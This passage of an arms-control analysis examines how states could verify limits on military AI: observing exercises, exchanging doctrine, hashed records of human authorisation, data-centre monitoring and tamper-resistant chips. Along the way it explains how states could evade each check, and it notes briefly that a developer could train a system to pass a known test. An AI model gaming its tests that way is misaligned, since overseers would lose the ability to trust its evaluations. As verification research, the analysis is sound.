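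Nuclear command is more like Saddam's security office than the missile factory, because inspectors would need the secrets that keep the state safe. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether the state was complying, but the infiltration in Iraq shows why a state might refuse. Coe and Vaynman also expect better sensors to help, since a state that can see enough from outside does not need inspectors. But AI that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images would help a rival destroy them as well as count them.

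### The "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two measures to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and the second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 military technologies.

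| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles: states had many ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, because states can observe what others do without reading their code. But a state can then respond only after the damage is done. A late response may be tolerable when the violation is a navy trailing a submarine, but not when it is a machine launching a missile.

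Their argument is convincing for code, but some of the AI that could encourage a first strike also needs equipment that outsiders can see. A missile shield needs interceptors, a submarine-tracking system needs sensors and drones, and the largest AI models need data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. For AI-enabled weapons, however, they rate verification as "very limited" now and still "limited" after the same effort.

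### Watching forces and exercises

A state can learn some things about its rival without the rival's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes such "national technical means" from methods that need the other state's consent and methods that need rules about advanced hardware. Intelligence agencies can use satellites and intercepted signals to see whether missile launchers have left their garrisons, submarines have left port or crews have moved warheads out of storage. This monitoring reveals little that the rival did not already expect others to see. The rival can evade it with camouflage or decoys, and can change how its computers treat a warning without moving any launchers.

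Exercises offer better evidence about autonomous weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. States could invite foreign observers, as European countries already do for conventional forces under the Vienna Document. According to Altmann, suspicious signs would include reactions too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. A state could evade detection by slowing its weapons down while observers were present. It could also test nuclear decision-support software indoors with recorded data, where observers would see nothing.

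Carnegie warns that China's new early-warning system could mistake an American missile test for an attack. Advance notice of the test would help China monitor American forces and also give it a reason to doubt a false alarm.

### Exchanging doctrine and test standards

Governments could also exchange documents describing which nuclear tasks AI may do and how they test the AI. Officials on each side would compare these with their own intelligence. Harack and colleagues distinguish between checking that the documents are authentic and checking that they are complete. Interviews with staff or evidence from spies may confirm that a document is genuine, but officials would find it very hard to prove that no secret annex exists.

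Intelligence agencies can check a specific declaration against what they find. If a government declares that its warning model never reports an attack without radar data, an intercepted message from an exercise could show that the declaration is false. A promise of "human control" is too vague to test this way.

Test standards are more delicate, because a rival that knew how often officers accepted false warnings could exploit their weaknesses. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that a developer who sees a test in advance can train a system to pass it without meeting the test's purpose. States should therefore share their methods but keep the test cases secret. They could also send experts to assess each other's procedures, as governments do for rules against money laundering.

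The United States once shared with the Soviet Union the technology behind permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. When it considered giving similar help to Pakistan, Pakistani officials feared that the technology might let Washington disable their weapons. Sharing a test method should cause less suspicion than sharing equipment, because a written procedure cannot contain a hidden means of disabling a system.

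### Joint demonstrations

In a joint demonstration, one state's engineers show the other's experts how a system works. For example, they might open a weapon to show that its AI has no connection to the firing mechanism, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy. Harack and colleagues think both demonstrations are technically possible but doubt that armed forces would agree to them, since almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. A weapon whose onboard AI has no connection to the firing mechanism could also still fire without human involvement if a remote computer sent the order.

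States can practise verification on mock-ups. Britain and Norway used mock warheads to develop methods for checking nuclear disarmament. Two nuclear powers could likewise build an imitation command post and work out how to prove that a launch order needs a human action. This would show which methods worked before either side risked revealing secrets, though it would not prove anything about their real command posts.

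Software can do some of the checking without revealing the data. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. The participants inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each could trust the result without seeing the others' data. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks the technology is ready for commercial AI but might not protect state secrets, because its designers were not trying to keep out the United States or China.

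### Records that a person gave the order

Since nobody can show in advance that a weapon will never attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann would check afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their scheme, which Altmann updated in 2024, works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and a video of the operator's hands. It also records the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
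2. Software turns this record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order. It sends a copy to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. The weapon's box records when the weapon fired, which has to be after the order.
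5. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections, while the state keeps the full records.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks and recalculates their hashes. If they match, nobody has altered the records.

The organisation would learn nothing useful from the hashes alone, and by the time it saw a full record, the information should no longer matter on the battlefield. Armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. But nobody has tested the whole scheme, and Altmann says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

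A state could cheat by staging the evidence. The hash proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. An operator who presses a button whenever the machine prompts him would also produce a perfect record. A state could also keep some weapons out of the scheme. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on routine inspections and national intelligence to find any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

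Random checks would work well for detecting frequent cheating. If 5 per cent of attacks lacked human approval, a check of 60 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if only one attack in 1,000 lacked approval, the same check would have only a 6 per cent chance of including it, and that attack could be the one that started a war. The organisation would also need the power to demand the record of any suspicious attack.

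This scheme suits drones and missiles in a conventional war. After a nuclear launch, there might be no one left to check the records. Nuclear powers could use the scheme in exercises and test launches to show that their normal procedure includes a person. This could not rule out a second, automatic procedure. The scheme would be hard to apply to cyberattacks, because a state would be creating evidence of operations it wanted to deny.

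### Monitoring data centres

Large computing facilities are easier to monitor than weapons because they use a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared projects followed the rules and that no large undeclared project existed.

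Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The technical checks could reveal more, but a state could probably get around them until engineers solve several problems. Governments could start the checks that rely on people much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

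Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 per cent chance of revealing a secret project, and the chances were independent, the three together would have a 78 per cent chance. But a government that threatened its engineers' families could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the real figure might be much lower.

A state could also hide the chips. If it had two million and inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of them, 20,000 would still be missing, enough for a project of the size that Baker and colleagues want to detect. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres, in which case inspectors could not look only for large buildings.

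Armed forces would worry about revealing where their chips were, because rivals planning to sabotage or bomb AI projects could use a list of data centres to pick targets. Harack and colleagues suggest equipment that would let inspectors monitor the chips closely without learning their exact location. They estimated in July 2025 that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, while wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

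Such monitoring could support a ban on superintelligence or a balance of AI capabilities, but it would miss small models inside NC3.

### Guarantees built into chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would seal an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two main uses. The second processor could prove that the chip had followed a rule, without revealing the model or data. It could also enforce the rule by blocking forbidden work.

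Rivals would first have to trust the device. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, so China would be unlikely to trust an American design. The two countries could design the device together, or each could supply its own processor, with the chip working only when both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

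An international organisation would also have to watch the factories, track the chips and test a random sample. If it tested one device in 1,000, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance would fall to about 10 per cent with 100 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent with one. A state would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model in secret, but perhaps only one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing secret training than at preventing theft.

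The biggest gap is older chips that lack the device. A state could store these, or make new chips without the device in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and expect intelligence agencies to search for hidden data centres, but they concede that nobody could prove that none exist.

FlexHEGs remain a proposal, though confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already offers some of the same functions. Limits are harder to verify on weapons than in data centres. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would run only one approved model, which would prevent the model from being changed after an inspection. But it would block ordinary updates, and few armed forces would buy a weapon whose faults they could not correct.

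### How the limits compare

The table compares the main limits that governments and researchers have proposed or adopted, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. The entries are rough estimates that assume current methods.

| Limit | What an outsider could observe | How fast a breach could occur | How soon an outsider would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on missile interceptors | Launch sites, radars, satellites and tests | Years | Usually before the defence was ready |
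| Minimum distance from early-warning satellites | Orbits | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Warheads stored away from missiles | Storage sites and convoys | Hours to days | Hours to days, if satellites have a clear view |
| Cap on submarine-hunting drones | Factories, ships and bases, but rarely drones underwater | Months | Months |
| Ban on building superintelligence | Data centres, power use, chip purchases and staff | Months to years | Months, or not at all if the project is well hidden |
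| Human control of conventional autonomous weapons | Exercises and attacks | Minutes, by changing a setting | Possibly never; within about a year if states kept secure records |
| Ban on trailing missile submarines | Sometimes the pursuing vessel | Hours | At once or never |
| National reviews and suppliers' limits | Published rules, audits and lawsuits, mainly in open societies | A day, by granting a waiver | Weeks to years |
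| Prompt notice of AI incidents | Only the notices that arrive | Hours, by staying silent | When the victim finds the incident |
| Ban on AI attacks against nuclear command | Only intrusions that the victim finds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to years, with the attacker often in doubt |
| Promise not to overpower rivals with advanced AI | Laws, statements and model specifications | Days, once the capability exists | Probably when the attack begins |
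| Independent warnings and a minimum time to decide | Published procedures | Minutes | Probably after a launch |
| No launch on warning | Published doctrine and some exercises | Minutes | After a launch |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | Published doctrine and some exercises | Minutes, if the equipment exists | After a launch, if ever |

These limits do not get more support when they are easier to verify. The United States, Britain, France and China have endorsed human control over nuclear use, which outsiders can hardly check. A cap on missile interceptors would be among the easiest limits to check, but the United States is expanding its missile defences.

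### Are unverified pledges worth having?

States often keep promises that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. These weapons offer little military advantage, so states have little reason to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a small *G* makes the right side negative, so the deal holds even if *τ* is zero.

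Human control over nuclear use may be a similar case. A state that secretly let a machine decide would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake, so it has a reason to keep humans in control whatever its rival does. To frighten its rival with an automatic launcher, it would have to disclose the launcher, which would reveal the breach. It might still build one in secret to guarantee retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

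A pledge can also change behaviour inside the state that makes it. Officers can cite it when they object to an order, and engineers can report a clear breach. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that would require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. They also argue that even a declaration would allow time to negotiate something stronger.

Altmann, however, insists that arms control treaties need verification. If a state can gain a decisive advantage by secretly keeping banned weapons, even an honest rival has a reason to keep some too. This objection is strongest for submarine tracking and attacks on nuclear command, where *G* could be very large.

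An unverified pledge can also make a state feel safer than it is. Leaders might see a 50 per cent chance that a rival is developing software to track their submarines, and the rival might then promise not to. If an honest rival would certainly make this promise and a dishonest one would make it 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the rival is developing the software falls only to 44 per cent. Leaders who treated the promise as proof might cancel the quieter submarines they needed.

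The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports both sides of the argument over whether limits need verification. It has no verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme. As the powers had expected, the violation did not overturn the nuclear balance, but the treaty did not stop the programme.

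Patell and Guest note that a state with a reputation for restraint finds it easier to reassure others. But a state that keeps its promise in secret cannot earn that reputation or easily answer a false accusation. Iraq could not prove that it had given up its banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it did not believe that Iraq had.

Governments should therefore make unverified pledges where they would want to follow the rule even if the rival cheated. For most states, such rules include keeping nuclear use under human control and requiring two independent warnings. A promise not to track submarines doesn't qualify, so a state that accepts one from a rival should keep paying for quieter submarines and decoys.
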